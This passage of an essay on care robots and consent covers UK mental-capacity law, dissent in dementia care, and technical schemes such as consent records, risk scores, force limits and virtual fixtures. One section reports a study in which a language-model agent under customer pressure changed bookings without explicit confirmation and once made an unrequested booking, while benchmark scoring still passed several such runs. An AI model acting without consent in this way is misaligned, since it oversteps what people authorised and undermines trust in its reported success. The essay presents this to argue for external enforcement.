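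Capacity can also change within a day. Mersey Care's *Common obstacles, challenges and barriers*, part of an NHS toolkit, gives the example of a person with dementia who makes decisions better in the morning and gradually loses that ability during the day. After a brain injury, capacity may change without any pattern. According to a passage quoted in Landmark Chambers' *Fluctuating capacity*, the Act does not expressly deal with such cases.

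*Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) distinguishes three possibilities for professionals who have to act at a given moment. If the person lacks capacity, they may act in her best interests. If she has capacity and agrees, they may act on her consent. If she has capacity and refuses, they may not act, except in special circumstances such as compulsory treatment for mental disorder. A carer can misjudge capacity in two ways. He may accept a refusal from someone who didn't understand it, and she may come to serious harm. Or he may override a valid refusal, which violates her rights and exposes him to legal action.

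### The steps before anyone decides for her

Carers must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide for herself, and a robot can help with much of this. It can use simple words, show a picture of the cloth and the arm, and repeat a sentence as often as she needs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, note that short prompts and clear confirmation phrases often work better than complex dialogue. Asking at the time of day when she is clearest may be the most useful help. But NICE, which issues guidance to health and care services in England, warns that supporting a decision doesn't involve trying to persuade the person.

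A human has to assess the capacity of the person receiving care. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* requires no formal procedure or paperwork for day-to-day care, but the carer must take reasonable steps to find out whether the person can make the decision. The robot may supply observations, such as how long the person took to answer, whether they could say what was about to happen, and whether they answered the same question differently two minutes later.

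The robot should not judge or score a person's capacity. The Mental Capacity Act forbids finding a lack of capacity merely from someone's age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. A program that learned to recognise incapacity from the faces and voices of people with dementia would come close to breaking this rule. A tired carer would also be tempted to accept its score. The robot's observations are more useful for spotting changes. If a resident who was lucid every evening last month has been confused for three evenings running, a nurse should check for a urinary infection, which Mersey Care lists among the temporary causes of confusion.

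If the person lacks capacity, the carer must next check whether she or a court has already settled the matter. A valid advance decision, in which a person with capacity refuses a medical treatment for a time when she may lack it, prevails even if everyone else thinks it is against her interests. She may also have made a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone she chose decide for her. A daughter with authority over her mother's welfare can refuse the robot on her mother's behalf, but only while her mother lacks capacity for that decision, and she must act in her mother's best interests. Authority over her mother's money does not allow her to make decisions about washing. A welfare attorney must be an adult individual, so nobody can appoint the robot. If the daughter has no power of attorney for welfare and a court has not appointed her as her mother's deputy, the carer should consult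 her, but she cannot make the decision.

If nothing has settled the matter, someone has to judge the resident's best interests. The Act requires that person to consider whether she will regain capacity and when, her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of her carers and family. They must also consider whether a less restrictive method would work equally well. If a wash can be delayed until the resident is more lucid, it usually should be.

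The *Code of Practice* leaves most daily care decisions to the carer most directly involved with the person at the time. A robot washing a resident cannot take this role, even though it is physically closest to her. The Act protects a person who "reasonably believes", when doing the act, that the resident lacks capacity and that the act is in her best interests. According to the official notes on section 5, this protection covers liability for battery, among other wrongs. A carer who approves an evening wash at nine in the morning can hardly hold the necessary belief when the wash begins unless he has checked on her again. How the protection applies to someone who acts through a robot appears to be untested, which is another reason for the carer to be nearby.

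### Assent and dissent

Assent means willingly accepting care, and dissent means objecting to it. A person can do either with or without capacity, which gives four cases.

| | She goes along willingly | She objects |
|---|---|---|
| She has capacity | She consents, and the robot may begin once any staff requirements are in place | She refuses, and nobody may go ahead |
| She lacks capacity | She assents, and the robot may begin if a carer has decided that the contact is in her best interests | The robot stops, and a carer decides what to do |

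A person who assents but lacks capacity is probably the easiest case to overlook, because nobody complains. The carer's decision, not the resident's smile, makes a wash lawful, though the scheme also requires the resident to be willing. For body-care contact, a carer would therefore decide on each occasion rather than rely on the care plan alone. For intimate contact, the carer would also attend. The robot would still ask the resident and need a sign of willingness, such as an outstretched arm.

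A recent change in the law could tempt developers to leave the carer out. Northern Ireland has its own capacity statute, and its health minister wanted to revise the code on deprivation of liberty (confining someone without valid consent). According to the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *What Does Deprivation of Liberty Mean Following the UK Supreme Court Judgment* (2026), the revision would let people aged 16 and over who lack capacity give valid consent by expressing their wishes and feelings. In June 2026 the Supreme Court approved this approach for the whole United Kingdom and overruled its stricter 2014 test. The judges held that if someone has a basic understanding of her living circumstances and shows that she accepts them, her opinion should be respected, according to passages reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026).

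The ruling concerns where and how a person lives. In its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026), England's care regulator tells providers that the ruling's definition of valid consent does not apply to consent to care and treatment. A resident who lacks capacity but is happy in the home may no longer count as deprived of her liberty, yet nodding cheerfully when offered a wash still does not authorise it.

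Even in decisions about liberty, contentment has not been enough to establish consent. Mills & Reeve's *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes a 16-year-old with a severe learning disability who was plainly content in his placement. The court found that he was not deprived of his liberty, but it did not think he understood the restrictions well enough to consent to them. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance is not automatically consent and asks practitioners to watch for sedating medication, fear of consequences and a wish not to be a burden.

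People may also express dissent to someone other than their carers. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) reports on a care-home resident who repeatedly objected to living there, but mainly to people from outside the home rather than to the staff she saw every day. The judge counted those objections. A resident could similarly let a robot wash her but tell her visiting daughter that she hates it, so staff should ask visitors what they have heard.

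### Stopping at any dissent

The robot must stop when the person objects, whether or not she has capacity. It therefore doesn't have to judge her capacity, which it can't do.

The robot also doesn't need to know whether she is objecting to the cloth, the machine or a pain in her shoulder. Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes a case in which a court concluded that the challenging behaviour of twin sisters with significant disabilities could not properly be read as an objection to where they lived. The court could weigh evidence about the sisters' whole lives before it interpreted their behaviour, but a robot has only about a second to interpret what a person does.

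The rule can do harm, though. Some people with dementia refuse washing for days, and urine or faeces left on the skin can cause sores and infection. When someone winces, a human carer can sometimes continue with a joke and a warmer cloth, and the person then enjoys the wash, but a robot that stops at every wince may never finish. A short-staffed home could also use a log showing "declined" on six consecutive mornings as an excuse for leaving someone unwashed. Scott and Ruck Keene quote a House of Lords committee, which found in 2014 that care providers sometimes used the presumption of capacity to support non-intervention or poor care.

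These drawbacks are a reason to apply the rule only to the robot. If a resident refuses the robot, a carer should come the same day. If each friendly approach by a carer has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a wash that the resident willingly accepts, then with one approach a day, the chance that she goes five days unwashed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. With two approaches a day, several hours apart, the chance falls to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that refusals are independent. A woman with an untreated sore might refuse all ten times for the same reason, so after several refusals, staff should look for a cause instead of adding attempts.

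The *Code of Practice* gives the example of Pedro, a young man with a severe learning disability and painful teeth who won't open his mouth to have them cleaned. His carers suggest an occasional general anaesthetic for cleaning and fillings, and his mother suggests painkillers. The dentist tries to involve Pedro, considers alternatives such as a mouthwash or dental gum, and concludes that an investigation under anaesthetic is in his best interests, followed by a review of his future care. Under the code, the decision must not be based on what would be less stressful for his mother and carers. Everyone involved responds to Pedro's refusal by looking for another way to care for his teeth, without forcing a brush into his mouth. A home that can't follow up refusals in this way shouldn't rely on a robot to wash people who often refuse.

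### How trained carers approach a person with dementia

Carers can often avoid a refusal by changing how they approach the person. Humanitude, a method that Y. Gineste and R. Marescotti proposed in 1979, trains carers in gaze, speech, touch and helping people to stand. *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* (Sumioka, Shiomi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in enough detail to show what a robot would have to copy.

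The carer approaches from the front, at or below the person's eye level, with her face about 20 to 30 cm away. She holds the person's gaze for more than half a second and speaks within two seconds of catching it, in a calm, low voice. Before the wash, she seeks the person's agreement. She first asks the person to move unaided. If there is no response, she says what she is about to do ("I'm going to wash your arms now") and then describes it as she does it. She supports an arm from below and never grabs it from above. She touches with her fingertips first and then her palm, and lifts her hand away in the reverse order. Afterwards she talks about how well the wash went and promises to come back, because the memory of a pleasant feeling can outlast the memory of the event.

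Sumioka and colleagues cite studies that report less aggressive behaviour and less refusal of care, but they acknowledge that scientific validation of the method is still at an early stage.

They also found much that robots could not do. People with dementia may answer with a blink or a very small movement, which even human carers struggle to distinguish from an accidental one. Developers had mostly tuned facial-expression software to younger adults in posed conditions, and speech recognition needed special adaptation. Scripts could announce a planned task but did not cover an accident during it. The hardest part was responding to each reaction as it came, which AI and robotics research had not achieved. No robot could perform all the stages of the procedure. Language models have probably made the spoken part easier since 2021, but they don't by themselves detect blinks or other small movements.

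Another difficulty is that a robot meant to calm a person might frighten them by coming too close to their face. Sumioka and colleagues report that people react to a hand approaching their face at an average of about 20 cm, which is close to the distance at which a Humanitude carer places her own face.

Parts of the method also conflict with the scheme. Humanitude carers keep one hand on the person throughout and favour slow, gentle strokes, many of which would be comfort contact if a robot made them. They treat the hands as a sensitive area and start with the upper arm, shoulder or back, whereas the scheme allows routine contact with the hand. Staff could reasonably move the hand to the body-care row for residents with dementia. Carers are also supposed to give the impression that they have come to spend pleasant time with the person, and to express afterwards that they enjoyed it. A robot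 that did the same would be misleading someone who is poorly placed to notice.

A robot might fit well into a technique for two carers, in which one talks and holds the person's gaze while the other washes her in silence, because two voices would confuse her. Denise could do the talking, including the announcements, while the robot washed. Sumioka and colleagues suggest instead that the robot describe the care aloud while the human makes eye contact and touches the person. That version is closer to what machines can do now, and it avoids robot touch.

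### Restraint and who may use it

Sometimes every approach fails and the person would be injured if left alone. Under section 6 of the Act, a carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to do something she resists, or by restricting her freedom of movement, whether or not she resists. The law protects a carer who restrains someone lacking capacity only if he reasonably believes that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and if it is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The Isle of Man's own Capacity Act comes into force in stages from April 2027, and the Isle of Man Government's *Frequently Asked Questions* states more directly that restraint must also be the least restrictive option and last for the shortest possible time.

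Washing a struggling woman's face because visitors are coming would fail this test, but cleaning faeces from broken skin might pass once staff have tried a different carer and a short wait. The harm must also be harm to her, so the section would not cover holding her wrist merely to stop her from hitting the robot's camera.

This definition is wider than the class of contact against refusal. The official notes on section 6 cite putting a seat belt on someone in a car as an example of restraint. If the robot fastens a wheelchair belt that the resident can't undo, it may restrict her movement even if she is happy to sit there. The scheme would class the fastening as body-care, so it needs an extra rule under which a carer decides each time whether the robot may do anything meant to keep someone who lacks capacity in place.

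As attorney, the daughter can approve restraint only if it meets the same tests of necessity and proportionality. If she forbids a contact within her authority, a carer who goes ahead loses the Act's protection, except when giving life-sustaining treatment or preventing serious deterioration while someone asks a court to decide. Howes Percival's *When Protection Becomes Restriction* (2026) points out that a power of attorney does not by itself authorise depriving a person of their liberty.

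Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody has to approve an act of restraint in advance. Fennell, in *The Mental Capacity Act 2005, the Mental Health Act 1983*, explains that the Act confers the power to restrain by giving carers a legal defence, and so without procedural safeguards like those of mental health legislation. At the moment of restraint, the main check is the carer's own judgement. A carer can feel a resident pull harder, see that she is terrified, and give up. The scheme therefore lets only humans make physical contact that a person refuses. Holding someone down is also unpleasant and takes staff away from other residents, which discourages them from doing it often, and a robot would reduce both burdens.

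### Whether a robot might be gentler

One could object that hurried carers are often not gentle. Two carers with nine residents to dress before breakfast may grip a woman's thin forearm hard enough to bruise it, and talk to each other instead of to her. A robot could limit its grip to 20 newtons, take half an hour, and record every force it applied, and it would not lose its temper. If a carer has already decided that restraint is lawful and necessary, it may seem perverse to insist that a person carry it out when a robot could be gentler.

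Restraint works only if it overcomes the person's resistance, which a force limit can prevent. If she pulls with 60 newtons against a grip limited to 20, she gets free. To restrain her, the robot would have to exceed the limit, which would then protect her only until she resisted strongly. A skilled carer can, for example, let go of the arm, talk for a minute and try from the other side, but this depends on reading her reactions.

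The evidence also includes no one who physically resisted. AIREC carried only a mannequin, and the volunteers in the touch experiments lay or walked calmly. A frail woman twisting in a robot's arms could break a bone even if every recorded force stayed below its limit.

The complaint about hurried staff still deserves an answer. Robots could fetch linen and wash the residents who are happy to be washed by a machine, which would give two carers time to attend to the woman who isn't without hurrying.

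### The resident at six in the evening

Suppose the resident with the weak side now also has dementia. At nine in the morning she is thinking clearly. She agrees to the robot washing her arms and lower body, and asks Denise to wait outside the curtain. She also tells Denise that the robot must never stroke her hand. She says that when she is muddled, it may wash her arms, but she wants a woman to do "the rest". Denise writes this down.

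By six she believes she is in her old house and is waiting for her husband. The robot arrives to get her ready for bed.

| From the morning | At six in the evening |
|---|---|
| Her yes to the two washes | Ended with those washes, but is evidence of what she accepts |
| Denise's approval of the intimate wash | Lapsed; the carer on duty decides afresh |
| Denise may stay outside the curtain | Lapsed; a carer attends any intimate contact |
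| The care-plan entry for arm washing | Stands, because it records that the task suits her |
| The robot may wash her arms when she is muddled | Stands as a wish for the carer to weigh, provided she goes along |
| A woman, not the robot, is to do the rest | Stands, and the robot obeys it |
| The robot must not stroke her hand | Stands, and the robot obeys it |

Her permissions mostly lapse while her refusals carry over, because a robot that wrongly relies on an old permission touches her without authority, whereas wrongly relying on an old refusal means a human washes her instead. She can withdraw any of the refusals when she has capacity. The staff have more latitude than the robot. Her wish for a female carer is not an advance decision about medical treatment, so they must consider it but may depart from it if, for example, only men are on duty and she is lying in a soiled pad.

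The evening carer, Amir, shows her the cloth and asks whether she would like her arms washed. She can't say what the cloth is for, even after he demonstrates on his own arm, so he concludes that she can't make this decision now. The wash could wait until morning, but her arms are sticky from supper and she is scratching them. He decides that a wash is in her best interests and stays to talk to her. She holds out her good arm and the robot begins. When it reaches for the weak one, she says "Get off", and it stops. Amir leaves that arm for the morning and asks a female colleague to change the pad.

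A care home resident may try to leave for her old house on some evenings and seem settled on others. The Department of Health and Social Care advises care homes to refer people who fluctuate in this way to the local authority, which can consider the separate question of whether the home is depriving them of their liberty.

Later she becomes frightened and takes hold of the robot's hand. Her instruction that morning, given while she had capacity, was not to stroke her, but her present wish also counts in any judgement of her best interests. The robot can respect both by keeping its hand still in hers while it calls Amir.

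## Keeping a permission within its task, time and body area

When the resident agrees to have her arms washed, she accepts one kind of touch for a few minutes. Software can keep the robot within those limits only if it records them in a form it can compare with a planned movement. Haklidir (2026) proposes such a record in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, as part of a framework for robots that pass tasks to one another.

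### From a spoken yes to a record

Haklidir's record has six fields:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

The table explains them and fills them in for an arm wash that the resident agrees to at 8:02.

| Field | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| H | The person who consents | The resident |
| A | Permitted actions | Wash with a warm cloth, dry, lift the left arm |
| S | Permitted places, including body areas | Both hands, forearms and upper arms |
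| T | Time window | 8:02 to 8:08 |
| E | Exclusions | No stroking of her hand |
| P | Whether the robot may pass the consent on | 0 (no), which is also the default |

The robot should record the permission in the words of its own question, because the person's answer may be only "Mm". Designers can define those words in advance, for example that "arms" means from the fingertips to the top of the upper arm, excluding the armpit. The answer can narrow the recorded permission but never widen it. If the robot asks about both arms, "Just the right one" removes the left arm, but "Oh, do what you like" doesn't add the neck.

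Before each movement, the software compares every planned contact with every field, and a single mismatch blocks the contact.

| Planned contact | Result |
|---|---|
| 8:04, cloth on her left forearm | Allowed |
| 8:05, cloth on her far upper arm while the robot's forearm rests on her stomach | Blocked: the stomach is outside the area |
| 8:20, cloth on her right hand after she spills her tea | Blocked: the permission has expired |
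| 8:06, cloth on her room-mate's left forearm | Blocked: wrong person |

The record needs some additions before a care robot could use it. In one of Haklidir's examples, the framework detects that a second robot is not among the agents a worker consented to, but none of the record's six fields lists agents. The working scheme adds the robot, any remote operator, and conditions such as a minimum water temperature.

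Refusals need a separate list. The record has a single time window for everything in it, so the resident's instruction never to stroke her hand would expire at 8:08 along with her permission for the wash. The robot should check lasting refusals before every contact, whichever permission is in force.

The record also covers only her consent, so the software has to look up the care plan and any staff approval separately. It shows what she agreed to at 8:02. If she pulls her arm away at 8:04, the robot stops, even though every field in the record still matches.

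### Checking who is in the bed

Recording a person's name in a permission is easier than checking that the robot has reached that person. The robot may go to the wrong bed, or staff may have swapped two residents' beds since yesterday. "Are you Mary?" is a poor check because a confused or deaf woman may say yes even if she isn't Mary. "What's your name?" is better, and the robot can combine it with a check that fails for different reasons, such as reading a wristband tag or comparing the person with a photograph.

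Suppose the robot goes to the wrong bed once in 200 visits, and its face check wrongly accepts the room-mate once in 100. If the two errors are independent, the robot would mistake the room-mate for the resident once in 20,000 visits. In a home with 40 residents and three visits a day to each, that would happen about every five and a half months on average. These rates are invented, but a face check that sounds accurate would probably not be enough for intimate contact. If the resident can't say her name, a carer should confirm who she is. The robot should check again whenever it has left the bedside.

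### When a permission ends

Many software permissions end at a fixed time, whether or not the work is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that scopes in OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving one program limited access to another, do not encode a task's purpose or expire when the task is complete. It uses the term "authority drift" for permissions that become broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the original grant.

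The arm wash has the same weakness. If the resident's arms are dry at 8:05, the record is still valid for three minutes, and a second wash would pass every check. Her permission should therefore end when the task does, or at 8:08 if that comes first. The robot told her the wash would take four minutes, and the permission allows two more for pauses. If the robot needs longer, it should tell her and ask for more time.

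*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a two-level arrangement that resembles the care plan. A user signs a long-term authorisation that lets the system create short-lived permissions for particular tasks until a fixed expiry date, but does not itself permit any action. A care-plan entry likewise gives the robot no right to touch anyone. However, the software agent's system creates its own short-lived permissions, whereas only the resident can agree to this morning's wash.

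*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, 2026) describes how software users who tire of permission prompts choose "Always Allow", so that a tool they approved for reading program code can later read passwords without asking. A permanent yes to "washing" would likewise let the robot move from the arms to the groin without asking. Li built a system that offers narrower permissions, and the 16 people who tried it chose these 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool. People may therefore accept narrow limits when they are easy to choose, though none of the 16 was deciding about touch.

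Even when each action is narrowly limited, several permitted actions can combine to do something the resident has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem in software agents with a monitor that shows the user the combined consequence of a pending action and the steps before it. Suppose the resident has said that she doesn't want her room-mate to see her undressed. The robot may loosen her nightdress to reach her upper arms, and it may open the curtain to fetch clean water. Each action is harmless alone, but if the robot opens the curtain before covering her, her room-mate may see her undressed. The software therefore has to check both the action and the state it will leave her in.

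### What the scope-creep formula measures

Haklidir calls it scope creep when a series of small handovers takes robots beyond the original consent, and measures it as

scope creep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

S₀ is the set of actions, places and times the person originally allowed, and Cₙ is the set the last robot in the chain is working with. The fraction is the share of Cₙ that lies inside S₀. A score of 0 means that the original permission covered everything the last robot may do, and a score of 1 means that it covered none of it.

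For the arm wash, the original permission covers six areas: two hands, two forearms and two upper arms. Suppose a second robot receives those six plus both sides of the neck. Six of its eight areas are permitted, so its score is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25. If it receives the six plus the groin, the score is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. The formula gives the groin wash a lower score than the neck wash because it counts every area equally. If the original permission covered more areas, a serious breach would score even lower.

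The score could help engineers find a handover procedure that regularly loses the limits on a permission. It is unsuitable for deciding whether a robot may touch someone, because any score above 0 means part of the plan lacks that person's permission.

### The risk score

Haklidir's risk score combines four reasons to doubt that an earlier consent still covers an action:

Γ = α·IR + β·Δt + γ·D + λ·A

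IR is how irreversible the action is. Δt is the time since the person consented, as a share of the longest delay allowed. D is the length of the chain of robots, as a share of the longest chain allowed. A is how ambiguous the person's consent is. All four run from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to 1. If Γ exceeds a threshold, the robot must get fresh consent or bring in a human.

In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The robot nurse delegates delivering her medication to a pharmacy robot, which delegates administering it to a bedside robot. Three of the permitted eight hours pass. Haklidir also scores moving a pillow for comparison.

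| Term | Weight | Medication | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Time since consent | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Length of chain | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ambiguity | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Risk score Γ | | 0.495 | 0.215 |

For the medication, the weighted terms sum to 0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495, which is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask the patient again. For the pillow, they sum to 0.04 + 0.075 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.215, which is below the threshold, so the robot may proceed.

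The medication result depends on the delay. If the bedside robot had given the tablets immediately, the score would have been 0.42, below the threshold, even though the patient never agreed to medication from a robot. Haklidir's framework detects this in a separate check, because medication is not in the record's list of actions.

The weakness of averaging is clearer when the contact is intimate. Suppose the resident agrees to an arm wash, and ten minutes later the same robot washes her groin. Irreversibility is 1, the maximum, and ambiguity is 0 because her words were clear. With Haklidir's weights and limits, the score is 0.4 + 0.004 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.444, still just under the threshold. The low scores for delay, chain length and ambiguity offset the maximum score for irreversibility.

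### Whether every touch is irreversible

Haklidir's framework would still stop that wash. It sorts actions into three tiers of irreversibility, and those in the highest tier need direct, fresh human consent whatever the score. "Physical contact with a vulnerable person" is in that tier, along with surgical incisions and throwing away someone's belongings.

This makes some sense, because taking the robot's hand away does not undo a woman's experience of feeling violated by the touch. As a rule for asking, however, it is hard to apply to small contacts. If the robot's hand leaves a resident's elbow and returns eight times during a two-minute walk to the bathroom, the rule, read literally, requires eight requests while she is trying to keep her balance. In the walking study by Leven and colleagues, the robot offered its arm at the start, and the working scheme similarly lets one announcement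 cover a short walk.

If "fresh consent" means agreeing once for the whole walk, the burden is small, but the rule then treats a steadying hand and a groin wash the same way. The rule also does not define who counts as vulnerable. A healthy customer having her buttocks massaged may not count, although that contact is far more intimate than a hand on a resident's elbow.

The medication example doesn't fit the rule either. Haklidir says medication "cannot be recovered" once a robot has administered it, yet scores it at 0.6, in the middle tier of partly reversible actions. If the bedside robot puts the tablet in the patient's mouth, it also touches someone who is presumably vulnerable. The action then belongs in the highest tier and requires fresh consent, regardless of its score of 0.495. If the robot hands her the tablet in a cup, it may not touch her at all. Moving the pillow would also change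 tier if the robot had to lift her head to do it.

A contact's class is therefore a better guide than irreversibility to how the robot should ask. Irreversibility still matters for care that leaves a lasting change, such as cutting hair or shaving off a beard. These count as body-care, but a resident who regrets a haircut has to live with it for months, so the robot should get separate permission for such changes.

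The framework is untested. Haklidir describes the notation as conceptual scaffolding and has not calibrated the weights or the threshold. Haklidir proposes asking regulators, clinicians and operators for starting values, then running laboratory studies, simulations and user trials. Haklidir acknowledges that the framework cannot detect coercion and does not yet model a person withdrawing consent. Any system that controls touch would need to model withdrawal from the start. The six-field record can be used without the rest of the framework, because checking a planned contact against it requires no weights.

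### Keeping the check out of the language model's hands

A language model that plans the robot's work could also check its plans against the record, but evidence from customer service suggests that it would be unreliable. *Concordat* (2026) tested two agents that were supposed to get an explicit yes before changing a customer's booking. One was a standard language-model agent, and the other had separate software that enforced the rule. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. When customers applied pressure, the standard agent sometimes made changes without a yes, and in one case it made a booking the customer never asked for. The agent with the separate software made no unconfirmed change in any run.

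The benchmark's scoring missed many of these violations. In one set of runs, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks but still received full marks for 8 of them, because the database ended up in the expected state. Similarly, checking that a resident's arm is clean does not show whether they agreed to the wash.

With one model, the enforced agent completed seven fewer task-runs than the standard one, largely because it repeatedly declined to act and then transferred customers to a human. In a care home, transferring to a human would often be the right outcome. The language model can still hold the conversation and propose movements, as long as it cannot edit the record or send commands to the motors except through the check.

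### How limits reach the motors

The robot's arm can still miss the permitted area after the check has passed. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that touched, pushed and scrubbed a person's forearm, upper arm and abdomen, with 140 runs for each control method. One method used π0.5, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, without extra training for the task. It made contact in 30 runs, always with the wrong part of the body. The ordinary task score still counted one of those runs as a success. The team calls this a stress test of an unprepared model, so the result does not predict how a robot trained for bathing would perform.

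The most successful method completed the task in the correct region in 72.9 per cent of runs. It located the target from a picture taken at the start and didn't update that location afterwards, which would be risky with a real person. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) reports that patients moved substantially, both by choice and because the washing pushed them. The area defined as "left forearm" therefore has to follow the resident's arm as it moves. The same paper reports that steadying the body takes much more force than wiping it, so the hand that lifts her arm and the hand that holds the cloth need separate force limits.

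PrioriTouch, the system developed by Madan and colleagues, shows how limits like these can shape an arm's movement. The robot arm has touch sensors along its length and receives a path for its hand to follow. One of its goals is to stay on the path. For each body part *b* that it touches, it has a second goal, which is to keep the force *f*(*b*) from exceeding a comfort limit *f*max(*b*). The controller tries to reduce the excess,

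J(b) = max(0, f(b) − fmax(b))

These goals can conflict. While the cloth is on the resident's far arm, the robot's forearm may press on her stomach, and raising the forearm may push the robot's elbow into her shoulder. PrioriTouch ranks the goals and pursues each one only through movements that don't disturb those ranked above it. If relieving pressure on her stomach ranks first, relieving her shoulder second and following the cloth's path last, the robot relieves her stomach even if the cloth has to stop short.

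The best ranking differs between people, so the robot learns it from what they say. If a person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the software records a request for slightly less force on the abdomen, and the arm withdraws to a safe position. A simulation copies the postures of the robot and the person and tests different rankings, and the robot resumes with the one it has learned. These simulations took 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the estimates of the person's preferences improved.

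Rehearsing in simulation spares the person the failed attempts but leaves her half washed for most of a minute. The procedure also resumes as soon as the software finishes its ranking. Under the working scheme, a complaint of pain is at least an ambiguous sign of refusal, so the robot would have to ask her before touching her again.

In the team's trial, eight volunteers kept still while the arm wiped ground coffee off them, once with PrioriTouch and once with a simpler controller that prioritised whichever contact exceeded its limit most. Seven preferred PrioriTouch. If the two controllers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7 per cent of the time.

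| Average rating (out of 5) | PrioriTouch | Simpler controller |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 3.06 | 2.53 |
| Safety | 4.65 | 4.59 |
| Comfort | 4.82 | 4.65 |

The ratings for safety and comfort were nearly the same, so better cleaning may explain much of the preference. The trial shows that the method can run on a real robot arm touching people, but not how well it works when the person moves or is in pain.

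### Why a low force limit is not a prohibition

Madan and colleagues calculate the comfort limit for each body part as

fmax(b) = 0.7 × fpain(b) × S(b)

The first factor is a safety margin, and fpain is the force at which people start to feel pain. S is a sensitivity ratio from the team's survey of where people would accept a robot's touch. It is the number of times respondents chose a body part, divided by the number of times they chose the most frequently chosen part.

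He and colleagues reproduce pain limits of 100 newtons for the forearm and 60 newtons for the abdomen. If respondents had chosen the forearm most often, its ratio would be 1 and its comfort limit 0.7 × 100 × 1 = 70 newtons. If they had chosen the abdomen half as often, its ratio would be 0.5 and its comfort limit 0.7 × 60 × 0.5 = 21 newtons.

The first difficulty with intimate areas is a lack of data. The pain limits come from *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), a study meant to set limits for accidental contact with factory robots. The researchers pressed on or struck 28 places on volunteers' bodies until it hurt slightly. They did not test the genitals or buttocks, and they did not test the chest muscle on women, out of respect for their personal boundaries.

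Suppose the groin has the same pain limit as the abdomen and respondents chose it 2 per cent as often as the most popular area. Its comfort limit would be 0.7 × 60 × 0.02, or 0.84 newtons, about a third of the average force with which the robot Cody wiped students' forearms. A robot could still rest a cloth on the resident's groin without exceeding that limit, and the controller would register no fault.

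Setting the force limit for the groin to zero doesn't prevent the robot from touching it. The controller would treat any force there as excess and try to reduce it, but only after the touch has begun. If another goal ranks higher, the contact may continue. A force limit also doesn't stop a gripper from lifting the resident's nightdress without pressing on her.

The formula is just as unsuitable once she has agreed to the wash. Cleaning properly may take several newtons, so a limit of 0.84 newtons, based on survey respondents' dislike of the idea of being touched there, would leave her dirty. One number cannot express both whether the robot may touch her and how hard. The record should determine whether a contact is permitted, and a force limit should apply only to permitted contacts.

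### A boundary around forbidden areas

Surgical robots already use rules called virtual fixtures to keep an instrument out of an area. *SlicerROS2* (2025), a paper on software for image-guided procedures, explains that they often stop a surgeon from steering an instrument into critical anatomy.

One method, in *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019), limits how fast an instrument may approach a boundary. If *d* is the remaining distance and *η* is a constant that the designer chooses, the rule is

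rate of change of d ≥ −η × d

With *η* set to 2 per second, an arm 10 cm from the resident's groin could approach at up to 20 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit would be 2 cm per second, and at the boundary the arm couldn't approach at all. The rule limits only movement towards the boundary, so the arm can always withdraw or slide along it. PrioriTouch can relax one force goal to meet another, but this limit would apply however the goals were ranked.

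It is harder to keep a robot out of an area of the body when the person can move in bed than when the target is fixed. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) builds forbidden areas directly from a model of the patient's anatomy but leaves moving and deforming bodies to future work. If the resident's hips shift towards the arm at 12 cm per second and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the gap shrinks by 2.4 cm before it reacts. The boundary has to lie at least that far outside the intimate area, plus a margin for errors in locating her body. If she rolls quickly, she may touch the arm whatever the software does.

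By default, the boundary would surround every intimate area and anywhere else she has ruled out. If she agreed to an intimate wash, the boundary would open for the agreed area and close when that part of the wash ended. It should apply to the robot's whole arm and to the gripper's hold on clothing and bedding, not only to the washcloth. Falls need an exception, because a robot barred from catching her round the hips could let her hit the floor.

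### Handing the task to another robot

Suppose the robot's battery runs low after it has washed one arm, and a second robot comes to finish. The resident agreed to the first robot, and the record's last field is 0, so the second has no permission to touch her. It should introduce itself and ask. The first robot can pass on information about her, such as which arm is weak and what she has refused, because this gives the second robot no additional permission. If the field were 1, the working scheme would allow a handover only between robots named to her in the original request.

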